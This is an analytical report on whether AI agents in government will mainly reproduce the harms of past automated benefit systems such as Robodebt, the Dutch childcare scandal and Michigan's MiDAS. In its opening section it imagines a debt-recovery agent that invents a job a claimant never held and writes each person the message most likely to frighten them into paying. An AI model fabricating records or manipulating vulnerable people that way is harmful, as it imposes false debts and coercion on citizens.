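# The claim that AI agents mainly speed up the harms of automated bureaucracy

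## What the claim says and how to test it

Government agencies have used software for decades to calculate benefits, look for fraud and collect debts, and some of these systems have harmed very large numbers of people. Agencies are now starting to try AI agents, which can carry out a task over many steps instead of returning a single answer. Some writers expect that agents will mostly repeat the earlier harms, but faster and to more people. Others expect a different kind of harm that existing safeguards will not work against.

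A benefits office that wants to recover overpayments could use a program that goes through every file once a month, compares the claimant's declared earnings with those an employer reported, and sends a standard letter when the gap exceeds a fixed sum. Officials would choose the formula, threshold and wording before the program ran. Or the office could give an AI agent access to the files, tax records and mail system, and instruct it to "recover overpayments". The agent would then choose which records to search, whom to write to and what to say, and it might treat two claimants in the same position differently.

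The agent in this example is invented, and real ones in government are still rare. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call agentic systems in the field "still in their infancy". Their example is Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot that began with hand-written rules. Its developers are upgrading it with a language model so that it can query state databases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, reported in January 2026 that the UK government was exploring agents for some public services by 2027, with employment guidance as an early experiment. The dispute is therefore largely about a forecast, and most of the evidence comes from older systems or from agents used outside government.

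### Automated decisions and agents

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or largely determine decisions about individuals, with little or no human judgement in each case. This includes decisions where an official simply approves the software's output.

Official definitions are usually broader. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, covers systems ranging from programs that calculate a payment by a statutory formula to machine learning, including software that only recommends a decision or gathers facts for one. New Zealand's Law Commission (2026), which is reviewing the government's use of such systems, also includes technology that only assists with decisions. The narrower definition fits this question better because the disputed harms arise mostly where no official examines the file closely.

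A fixed-rule system still depends on human judgement, but officials and programmers exercise it earlier, when they write the criteria. Rystrøm and colleagues describe this as discretion moving from individual officials into software. An agent partly reverses the move by bringing back choices about individual cases, though no official makes them.

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses many of the steps itself and acts through tools with limited supervision. Tools are connections to other software, such as a database or an email account. This definition is close to the working criteria in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, which are autonomy, complex goals and direct action on the outside world. It excludes many products that are called agents. The ICO has seen sellers use the term for chatbots with no connection to outside tools. Limited supervision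 still means some supervision, and the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

The two categories overlap, because an agent that decides whether a person owes the state money is also making an automated decision. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its agent report, treats it as one. The comparison is therefore between older automated decisions, whose method people fixed in advance, and newer ones, whose method the software partly works out as it runs.

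### Four measures of agency

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Each is a matter of degree, and they decline to draw a line between agents and other software. The benefits office's two systems compare as follows.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Fixed-rule program | Agent |
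|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it | Low: officials wrote every step | High: officials named only the result |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no human in between | High if letters go out unread, low if an official checks each one | The same |
| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if built or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective | Low: it applies a formula and keeps no score | High if the measure of success is money recovered |
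| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on long-range predictions | Low: each file stands alone | Higher: a second letter can depend on the reply to the first |

Directness of impact does not distinguish AI agents from older automated systems, because even a very simple program can act on people without a human in the loop. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, did this. Chan and colleagues make a similar point with factory robots, which run for long periods without an operator but, on their account, have no agency because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. The benefits program is similarly narrow, though its product is a demand for money from a person.

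The goal-directedness row needs a caution too, because a benefits office may well have a savings target, and managers may choose a harsh formula to meet it. But the program does not change its behaviour when savings fall short of the target, whereas an agent might.

The dispute depends mostly on underspecification, which some other schemes leave out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build "agentic profiles" by grading agents on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect the world), goal complexity and generality. Their scheme is useful for comparing products. But the overpayments agent would score low on generality because it does one job in one office, even though it would have wide freedom in how to do that job. The ICO lists the same four measures and adds underspecification as a fifth.

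Because these are matters of degree, an agency can adjust them. If an official must approve each letter, the agent's impact is less direct. If the agent may use only three approved letters and one approved formula, it has few choices left and becomes an expensive version of the old program. The ICO notes that organisations deploying agents can often restrict what actions the agents take and what data they can reach. Whether agents repeat old harms will therefore depend partly on how tightly agencies restrict them, so arguments about the technology alone cannot fully settle the question.

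### The thesis as three claims

The continuity thesis is the claim that AI agents mainly reproduce the known harms of automated bureaucracy, faster and at larger scale. It contains three claims:

1. The causes are the same. People come to harm because somebody wrote a bad rule, supplied bad data, or ran an institution that had reasons to tolerate errors in its own favour.
2. The harms are the same. People receive false debts, lose payments they were entitled to, and face decisions that nobody will explain.
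3. Only speed and volume rise.

The harm can be old while its cause is new, or the reverse. Suppose the overpayments agent invents a job that a claimant never held. Language models do produce plausible falsehoods like this, and the ICO warns that agents may pass them on to databases and other agents. The false debt that results is an old harm, but no bad rule produced it, and the records were correct until the agent added to them. Or suppose the office is under ordinary pressure to bring in money, and the agent writes each person the message most likely to frighten them into paying. The cause is familiar, but the harm is at least partly new, because a standard letter isn't tailored to each person's fears.

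A defender of the thesis can reply that the invented job resulted from careless purchasing, an old institutional failing, because the office bought unreliable software and did not check it. That is true, but almost any machine's failure can be traced to somebody who chose to use it. If "institutional incentives" covers every such choice, no possible event could count against the first claim. Tracing failures to people also doesn't distinguish the two sides, since Chan and colleagues, who think agency in software is real and growing, insist that it shifts no moral responsibility from people to machines. The first claim has content only if "cause" has a narrower meaning, namely what officials would have had to change to prevent this particular harm.

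The word "mainly" means that one unprecedented incident would not refute the claim. Agents could sometimes do things that no benefits program ever did, as long as most of the harm they cause is familiar. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because it doesn't specify what "mainly" refers to. It could refer to the number of people harmed, the severity of what happens to them, or where regulators should spend their effort. The choice affects how ten thousand people with a wrongly reduced payment compare with one agent that corrupts a national register. The most natural reading is the number of people harmed by public bodies' use of agents over the next several years. A claim about much more capable agents further in the future would need its own evidence.

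"Continuity thesis" is a label for a position assembled from several authors, few of whom state it in this form. Part of it comes from critics of automated government, and part from a broader view of AI as an ordinary technology, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They stress continuity between AI's past and future effects on society, and describe AI as "an amplifier of existing instabilities". But they are writing about AI in general, and benefit offices are a small part of their subject. They also accept that handing AI systems larger tasks "end-to-end" would raise safety risks, because people would see and control less of what the systems do.

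Other authors partly agree with both sides. Chan and colleagues say that automated decision-making often shows diffuse, long-term harms similar to those they expect from agents, and they call their own work a continuation of the research on it. They also name two differences: agents lack explicit instructions on how to do the task, and the systems they consider can make decisions over long periods in open-ended settings. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) leaves open whether agents will continue or reverse the effects of earlier digitisation, which made bureaucracies more standardised and legible. Agents could extend those effects by helping with documentation, or set them back because nobody can fully explain how agents reach their outputs.

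### Telling "more" from "different"

A difference in kind is a change in a harm's cause, its pattern, or the remedies that work against it, not just in its amount. This definition gives three tests, which no author in the dispute sets out together. They are a way to compare arguments whose proponents otherwise tend to talk past each other.

The test of cause is to identify what officials would have had to change to prevent the harm, and to check whether this is one of the things that went wrong in older systems. The test of pattern is to look at who gets hurt, how many people are hurt at the same time, and how the damage spreads and comes to light. The test of remedy is to see whether the checks that work on older systems still work. These include an agency's own precautions and recourse, which is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, contest it and get it corrected. The Commonwealth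 Ombudsman advises agencies to test and verify their rules, make sure they can document and explain decisions, offer review, and have a way to find out how far an error reached so that they can repair it. Several of these measures depend on there being a rule that somebody can read.

Rystrøm and colleagues use a related test, but to classify AI systems. They hold that a technical distinction between two systems matters when it changes the implications for public values such as accountability or procedural justice. A change that affects whether a citizen can contest a decision therefore counts, but a gain in predictive accuracy alone does not. By that standard, agents are a separate class of system. Their typology does not refute the continuity thesis, which is about harms rather than kinds of system. An agent could need a new kind of oversight even if most of the harm it did came from a bad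 formula that an official gave it.

An example with invented numbers shows how "more" and "different" can describe the same event. The fixed-rule program contains an error and sends 2,000 wrong debt letters in a month. The office replaces it with the agent, which sends 20,000 in a month. That is ten times as many, so "more of the same" is accurate as far as the count goes.

Whether it is also different depends on how the agent produced the letters. If the agent applied the old formula to more files, every letter contains the same mistake. Officials can correct the formula, run the files again and cancel the debts together, so the cause and the remedy are the same as before. But the agent may have made different errors in different letters. It may have matched some people to the wrong employer by surname, read old payroll entries as current for others, and written to a third group because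 people like them had paid quickly before. In that case, officials have no single formula to correct. Finding one mistake tells them little about the next letter, and a claimant's successful appeal doesn't help a neighbour whose debt came from another error. The total is still 20,000 letters, and "ten times more" is still accurate, but the office needs a different way to correct them.

Contrary to the thesis, greater speed and volume can also change the kind of harm. In the simple case, every letter repeats the old formula's mistake. Say one recipient in twenty appeals, and the tribunal can hear 250 appeals a month. The old program produced 100 appeals, which the tribunal could clear within the month. The agent's letters produce 1,000, which take four months. If the office starts collecting after 60 days, many people will pay a debt they do not owe before anyone hears their case. The cause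 of the error is the same as before, but the higher volume has stopped the remedy from working in time.

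## How automated benefit systems harmed people before AI agents

Most of the evidence about harm from automated government comes from a few benefit systems that failed on a large scale, three of which come up repeatedly in the argument about agents. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false welfare debts between 2015 and 2019. In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded ruinous repayments from tens of thousands of parents who had received childcare benefit, many of whom it treated as fraudsters. In the US state of Michigan, software called MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud from 2013 to 2015. None of the three systems involved an AI agent, and only the Dutch authority used machine learning. According to the continuity thesis, agents will repeat these harms.

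### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The Social Security Act 1991 sets payments this way so that people get help in the weeks when they need it. The tax office's records were less detailed, because employers reported how much they had paid each worker over a period that could be as long as the whole financial year.

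Robodebt used the tax record to check the fortnightly reports. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. Its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length, gives the steps:

1. Software at the Department of Human Services compared the employer's figure with the earnings that the person had declared.
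2. Where the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. This is income averaging.
4. If the averaged income in any fortnight was above what a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt. A 10 per cent penalty could come on top.
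5. The department collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or sending in debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights, she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (the real rules were more complicated). Her employer has reported only the yearly total, so the software spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights.

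| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$500 |
| Correct benefit | None | A$500 |
| Benefit according to averaging | Not relevant | A$50 |

The A$50 comes from the invented income. Averaged earnings of A$1,000 are A$900 over the threshold, half of A$900 is A$450, and A$500 minus A$450 leaves A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. The penalty brings her calculated debt to A$6,435, when the correct debt is zero.

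Averaging creates a false debt only when the work is irregular and the record of it is loosely dated. If she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, the average would have matched her pay. If the employer had given exact dates, averaging would have spread the A$26,000 over only the 13 fortnights she worked and assigned nothing to the others.

Welfare recipients often had irregular earnings. *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation, reports that around 53 per cent of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one period to the next. It also quotes a student who had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study, and whose earnings the department averaged over the whole year. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) reports, from departmental data, that fewer than one in ten of the department's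 own clients had stable fortnightly incomes. Terry Carney had ruled against Robodebt as a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, so he is not a neutral observer, but the courts later accepted the same point about irregular earnings.

### What automation changed

For years before the automated Robodebt scheme, the department matched its files against tax records. Its officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with that person's agreement that the result was about right. When the records did not match, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient, and if necessary required the employer to supply more exact pay records. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to raise a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

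The Royal Commission found that officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and that from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week, not all of which ended in a debt. Accounts of the scheme often treat reviewed files and notifications as the same measure and say that interventions jumped from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, which implies a 52-fold increase.

The department's plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. That is about 289,000 for each year, roughly 14 times the 20,000 or so that officers had previously reviewed. Officers had picked the files with the largest discrepancies, and the commission thought that these had probably already yielded most of the money overpaid in those years. Reviewing the rest meant pursuing many people who owed little or nothing.

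Officials also made recipients do the checking. The department asked people to account for earnings up to five years old, though its own website had told them to keep payslips for six months and some employers had gone out of business. To push people online, officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer opened, and a failure to reply triggered averaging. Officials could have foreseen that many people would not reply, because only about 40 per cent had made contact during trials in 2015. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

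Replying could be as harmful as not replying. People who logged on and confirmed their employer's figure, correctly believing it was what they had earned that year, got no warning that the software would then average it. *Robodebt*, Moynihan's analysis of the scheme, describes a long page of legal text with a "Next" button at the bottom. By clicking the button, people admitted the overpayment and agreed to repay it, and many clicked without reading all the text.

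The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and it could count the same wages twice when an employer's name differed slightly between two records. Averaging still caused most of the harm, but even this standard example of one bad formula included errors that varied from file to file. A sharp contrast between uniform errors in old systems and scattered ones in AI agents would therefore oversimplify.

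Officials accepted all this largely to save money. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new matching scheme, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Ministers talked about welfare cheats, although the evidence before the commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Officials judged the scheme by gross savings, according to Moynihan, so a false debt counted as a success as long as somebody paid it.

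### Three years to stop and ten to compensate

The scheme began full operation in September 2016. By December, the press had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had learned of the debt only when a collector contacted them. That month, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister and explained the averaging error. The government kept the scheme going for almost three more years, despite objections from some of its own staff and lawyers.

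None of the usual checks stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the scheme's rules matched the law. Department employees had contributed a good deal to that report, and ministers cited its finding against their critics for years. Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal if they could work out from the department's papers what had happened, and several tribunal members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them.

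One person's successful appeal may therefore not help a neighbour whose debt contains the same mistake. Because the mistake is shared, someone with authority could correct it for everyone, but only if they were willing to do so.

Two court cases in 2019 forced the government to change its practice. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt to zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case with a court declaration to that effect, and on 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaged data alone. A class action began the same day.

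In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the total damage at no less than A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid some A$751 million. The Royal Commission's figures are almost the same, with A$746 million refunded and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. Carney gives 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The counts of people probably differ because the court counted only debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The 433,000 figure is safer because it describes a harm that the courts have examined.

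People borrowed money, ran up credit cards and sold cars to pay their Robodebt debts, and some of those who received debts died by suicide. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judge refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The latest settlement includes a new category for people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

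In May 2020 the government promised to refund the averaged debts that people had paid and cancel the rest. The first class-action settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, added A$112 million in compensation. The judge then saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission later uncovered thousands of documents that the applicants had never seen. Their lawyers used these to claim misfeasance in public office, arguing that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement, so the claim never went to trial.

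Beach approved that settlement on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier payment: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Anyone from whom the government recovered an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires evidence. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a guide from Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. Individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than a decade after the first letters.

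About 125,000 people registered for this money, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young's report for the news agency AAP. That is fewer than a third of the 433,000 with unlawful debts. Most victims have recovered what they paid, because the earlier refunds did not require registration, but compensation for the harm itself will go mainly to those who registered. The cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to the same report. Most of that is debts the government should never have raised.

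### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents a share of their childcare costs in advance, based on the income and hours they expect. The tax authority administers the benefit and checks claims afterwards. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model to help decide whom to check. The model learned from past files which features were associated with incorrect claims, gave applications a risk score, and passed those with the highest scores to officials for examination. The officials were not told what had produced a score.

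One of the features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of second nationalities after it no longer needed them, and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

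The model affected who came under suspicion, but a separate rule determined how much they lost. If parents could not prove that they had paid their own contribution in full, the tax authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. For example, a family with childcare costs of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000 might have receipts for only €1,500 of the €2,000 it should have paid itself. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would recognise €11,500 of costs and reclaim about €417, but under the all-or-nothing rule it reclaimed the full €10,000. Families who had made a small administrative mistake, or whose childminding agency had kept poor records, ended up owing tens of thousands of euros over several years. The authority often also refused them a payment plan because it had labelled them as acting with intent or gross negligence.

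People made most of these decisions. Officials examined the flagged files, and some of the worst treatment began when the authority investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to every parent on their books. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later, which Moynihan cites as evidence that politicians underestimate the political risk of such failures.

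The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families from one agency in 2017, so here too a warning came years before the correction. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Nearly 70,000 had applied for redress when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and those who can show greater losses receive more.

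### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with those of employers. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire with set answers and a ten-day deadline. Many of the claims were years old, and those claimants no longer checked their agency accounts. If a claimant didn't reply, or the answers fit certain patterns, the software issued a finding of fraud without any official having to read it.

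The rule resembled Australia's. In later federal litigation, claimants described a practice called income spreading, in which the software averaged a person's earnings over a calendar quarter. If someone earned US$6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, the software would attribute about US$462 to each week, so a truthful report of no income in week ten would appear false.

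The consequences were harsher in Michigan than in Australia, because the software classified claimants as dishonest as well as overpaid. Michigan law at the time allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of US$1,000 became a debt of US$5,000 before interest. The state took wages and tax refunds to collect these debts.

The agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in 2015. Under pressure from a lawsuit and the legislature, it reviewed its earlier findings and published the results in 2017, reporting those made by computer alone separately from the rest.

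| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the review found no fraud in about 44,000 of the roughly 62,800 fraud findings, or 70 per cent. Some of these people may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

These are the best figures in any of the three cases on how much human involvement helps, but they don't isolate its effect. Nobody assigned claims at random to the two groups, and the ones that staff handled may have been different to begin with. Nearly half of the fraud accusations in the second row were still wrong, so staff offered little protection, and "some human involvement" could mean very little. The comparison supports having people look at cases, but it gives no reason to think that their presence alone makes a system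 safe.

Michigan refunded about US$21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue for damages, and later that year the state agreed to settle for a further US$20 million, about seven years after the fully automated findings ended.

### The sequence the cases share

The three cases followed roughly the same course. An agency adopted a faulty rule. Software then applied the rule, or selected people for officials to apply it to, without anyone properly reviewing each file. Citizens had to disprove the result, appeals were too weak to stop the system, and the errors were corrected late.

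The shift in the burden of proof fits these cases best. Australia and Michigan treated silence as an admission, and Dutch parents had to document every euro. In each case the agency had more information and staff than the person it was accusing, but gave that person the harder task. "One faulty rule" fits less well. It describes Australia's income averaging, but the Dutch harm required both a suspicion and a repayment rule, and Michigan's MiDAS combined bad matching with a questionnaire that treated confused answers as evidence of fraud. Automatic application fits the Netherlands worst, because many of the Dutch decisions were not automated under the definition of automated decision-making used here.

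Outsiders understood what was wrong with Robodebt within four months, but the government took much longer to admit it. A less famous Australian error, known as apportionment, went unnoticed from 2004 to 2020. Officials misapplied the law when a person's pay period overlapped two benefit periods, which could leave small underpayments or overpayments each fortnight. Carney describes the mistake as unintentional. Large false debts produce complaints, but errors of a few dollars can last much longer because the people affected have no reason to look for them.

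The pattern continued despite the reforms that followed Robodebt. Australia's system for suspending the payments of jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations had the opposite kind of fault, because the law had changed and the software had not. Carney recounts that Parliament had replaced an automatic penalty with a decision that took account of the person's circumstances, but nobody programmed the change. The law also gave people 28 days to get back in touch, counted from the date they first heard about the problem, but the software counted from the missed contact. That error was enough to put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments, without any minister having to intend it.

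Very little of this required advanced technology. Income averaging needs only division, comparing two databases was routine long before 2013, and an office could treat silence as agreement using only paper. Australia came close to doing so in 2015, when staff ran a version of the scheme that later used software. That version already relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt when nobody replied. The Dutch risk model is the only component that counts as AI in the modern sense, and even there the repayment rule made the consequences of a check disastrous. On the test of cause, officials could have prevented most of the harm by dropping a rule or asking an employer for dates.

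Software mattered because it could apply the bad rule without an officer reading each file. Officers could get through only about 20,000 files a year, which limited how many people the rule reached, and they would often have noticed that a person had simply changed jobs. Robodebt saved less labour than promised, though, because its online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

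The technology did make the harm easier to repair. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for debts based on averaging and cancel them all together. By June 2021, within about a year of promising refunds, it had paid back A$707.9 million. Dutch officials, by contrast, have had to reconstruct what happened to each family from decisions made by many people, and they were still doing so more than five years after the Dutch government fell.

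## Why critics of automated government expect agents to repeat these harms

Lawyers and social researchers who study these failures mostly blame the institutions that used the software. On their account, an agency wants to spend less or recover money, and it has power over people who depend on it and cannot go elsewhere. Software lets it use that power on more people with fewer staff. Few of the people it wrongs can fight back, so the agency has little reason to correct its mistakes and does so slowly or never. An AI agent would replace the software but leave these conditions in place, so the critics expect the same harms to continue.

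Moynihan calls one version of this aim "clawback logic", the imperative to demand back money that the state believes it paid out wrongly. He expects automation to go badly wrong once this becomes its purpose at the expense of other values, because governments have such strong powers to collect debts. *The Automated Administrative State*, by the American law professors Calo and Citron (2021), describes how Michigan's legislature increased those powers in 2011 by letting the unemployment agency seize people's wages, tax refunds and bank funds without a court order. The agency then commissioned MiDAS, a fully automated system that officials expected to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of the agency's staff. In the system's first year, fines for alleged fraud rose from US$3 million to US$69 million.

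Some of the best evidence for this view comes from programs that use similar technology for a different purpose. American schools use software to compare their lists of pupils with lists of families on benefits and register the matching children for free lunches. As with Robodebt, no official checks each match. But a false match gives a child a free lunch, whereas one in a debt program sends someone a bill. The comparison is loose, since finding a name on a list is much easier than working out what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Still, it suggests that the harm depends heavily on what the agency is trying to do and who bears the cost of a mistake.

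### How programmers end up making policy

Citron made the legal version of this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008), before any of the three scandals. When an American agency makes a general rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and let the public comment. When it decides an individual's case, it has to tell the person why and offer a hearing. Citron argues that automated systems make rules and decide cases at once, often without following either procedure. A programmer who encodes a rule wrongly has in effect made a new rule for everyone without public comment, and each person affected sees only their own result.

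Citron gives several reasons why rules change when programmers translate them into code. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, programmers seldom know much about welfare law, and yes-or-no questions are the easiest to encode. The food stamp rules of the time limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer under pressure might encode the three-month limit and leave out the rest.

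Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income limits that no law had authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 per cent before the system started to 7.4 per cent a year later, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent. Staff had to enter fictitious data to work around the errors.

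Not all of Colorado's errors saved money, since the system also gave food stamps to college students who did not work the hours that federal law required. Calo and Citron say that programmers introduced wrong rules "more often by mistake or inattention than by malice or intent". This seems to conflict with the claim that the harm starts with an institution's aims. Both can be true only if the aims explain why an agency accepts a risky system and is slow to repair it, not why a programmer wrote a particular wrong rule. Agencies automated to cope with budget shortfalls, and many used the same designers for very different programs because it was cheaper. In Colorado, programmers left some incorrect rules in place for long periods despite heavy pressure to fix them.

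Citron also explains why hearings may fail to expose an error that affects many people. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against its likely benefit. Suppose an expert examination of the software costs US$50,000 and one claimant stands to lose US$2,000. Because each hearing considers only one claimant, the examination looks too expensive even if 1,000 people have the same problem and US$2 million is at stake.

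AI agents would weaken part of this mechanism. A language model can read rules in ordinary English, so a programmer no longer has to reduce six exceptions to yes-or-no questions. Citron worried that agencies would prefer crude policies because they were easier to code, and in Massachusetts technical staff did talk officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate. Language models could reduce the pressure to choose policies that are easy to code.

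But the translation of law into rules may just happen elsewhere. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that agencies cannot rely on a language model's output alone, because it is uncertain and they must be able to defend their decisions in law. They therefore surround the model with thresholds, exception rules, standard reasons and records. Someone has to turn the law into those criteria, and can get it wrong much as Colorado's programmers did. Peterson's argument is theoretical and comes with a mathematical model, so it describes one way the old problem could return but doesn't measure how often it does.

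### Agencies that cannot explain their own decisions

Calo and Citron think the damage extends beyond fair procedure. The usual justification for legislatures giving agencies power is that agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. An agency gives up both when it hands its decisions to software its staff do not understand, and so loses much of the justification for its authority.

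Their main example is home care in Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses visited disabled people on Medicaid to assess how much help they needed. The state then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm to save money. One man had had a foot amputated, and the algorithm cut his care because he had no "foot problems". Nearly half the recipients were worse off, and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They had missed the errors that the claimants' lawyers found, and in many cases lacked the expertise to find them.

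These critics see hiring a private contractor as different from automation, because a contractor can still know the subject, use discretion and give reasons. They would allow software in government, but want agencies to choose technology that adds to the agencies' own expertise. They accept that officials could in principle learn to understand their systems, but after two decades of evidence they doubt that officials will.

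The argument applies readily to AI agents, since nobody can find a language model's reasons by reading its code, as an expert could have done with the Arkansas formula. Language models can also write plausible justifications for any decision, so an agency could send every claimant a fluent explanation while its officials understood the decision no better than those in Arkansas did.

A current example is Australia's disability insurance scheme, which is supposed to fit each person's budget to their needs. Its costs grew faster than expected. Carney reports that the agency has tried using Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to prepare draft budgets for its planners. As in Arkansas, the scheme is under cost pressure, disabled people depend on it, and software helps decide how much support they get. However, a planner still considers each draft, so this is not an AI agent, and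 Carney reports concerns about the trial but no measured harm.

A separate change to the scheme complicates the critics' case. People currently support their claims with medical and other specialist reports, which unfairly favours those who have money or know how the system works. From mid-2026 the agency is trialling a standard assessment, based on an interview and a scoring tool, that will not rely on such reports. Claimants who could never afford a specialist may do better under the new process, although critics worry about replacing individual judgement with a standard tool.

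### Why poor people are exposed first

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes data-driven welfare as "more evolution than revolution", a continuation of punitive ways of managing the poor that began in the 1820s. The poorhouse, where people had to live to receive help, was meant to deter them from asking for it. Later, "scientific charity" investigated applicants to separate the deserving from the undeserving. Eubanks argues that today's systems use databases and predictive models to do both.

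Her clearest case is Indiana, which denied one million applications for health care, food stamps and cash benefits in three years. Its new system treated any mistake on an application as a "failure to cooperate", so confused or ill applicants looked uncooperative, much as Michigan's software made confused claimants look like fraudsters. Denials rose by 54 per cent, but the governor kept the system, which the state had bought under a US$1.4 billion contract.

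Eubanks thinks governments direct their most invasive systems at poor people, and the technology gives everyone else enough distance to accept choices they might otherwise find inhumane. Her argument also explains why well-meant technology can disappoint. In the 1990s, American lawmakers replaced food stamp coupons with a payment card, partly so that shoppers would no longer face insults or refusals at the till. New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* points out that the stigma continued.

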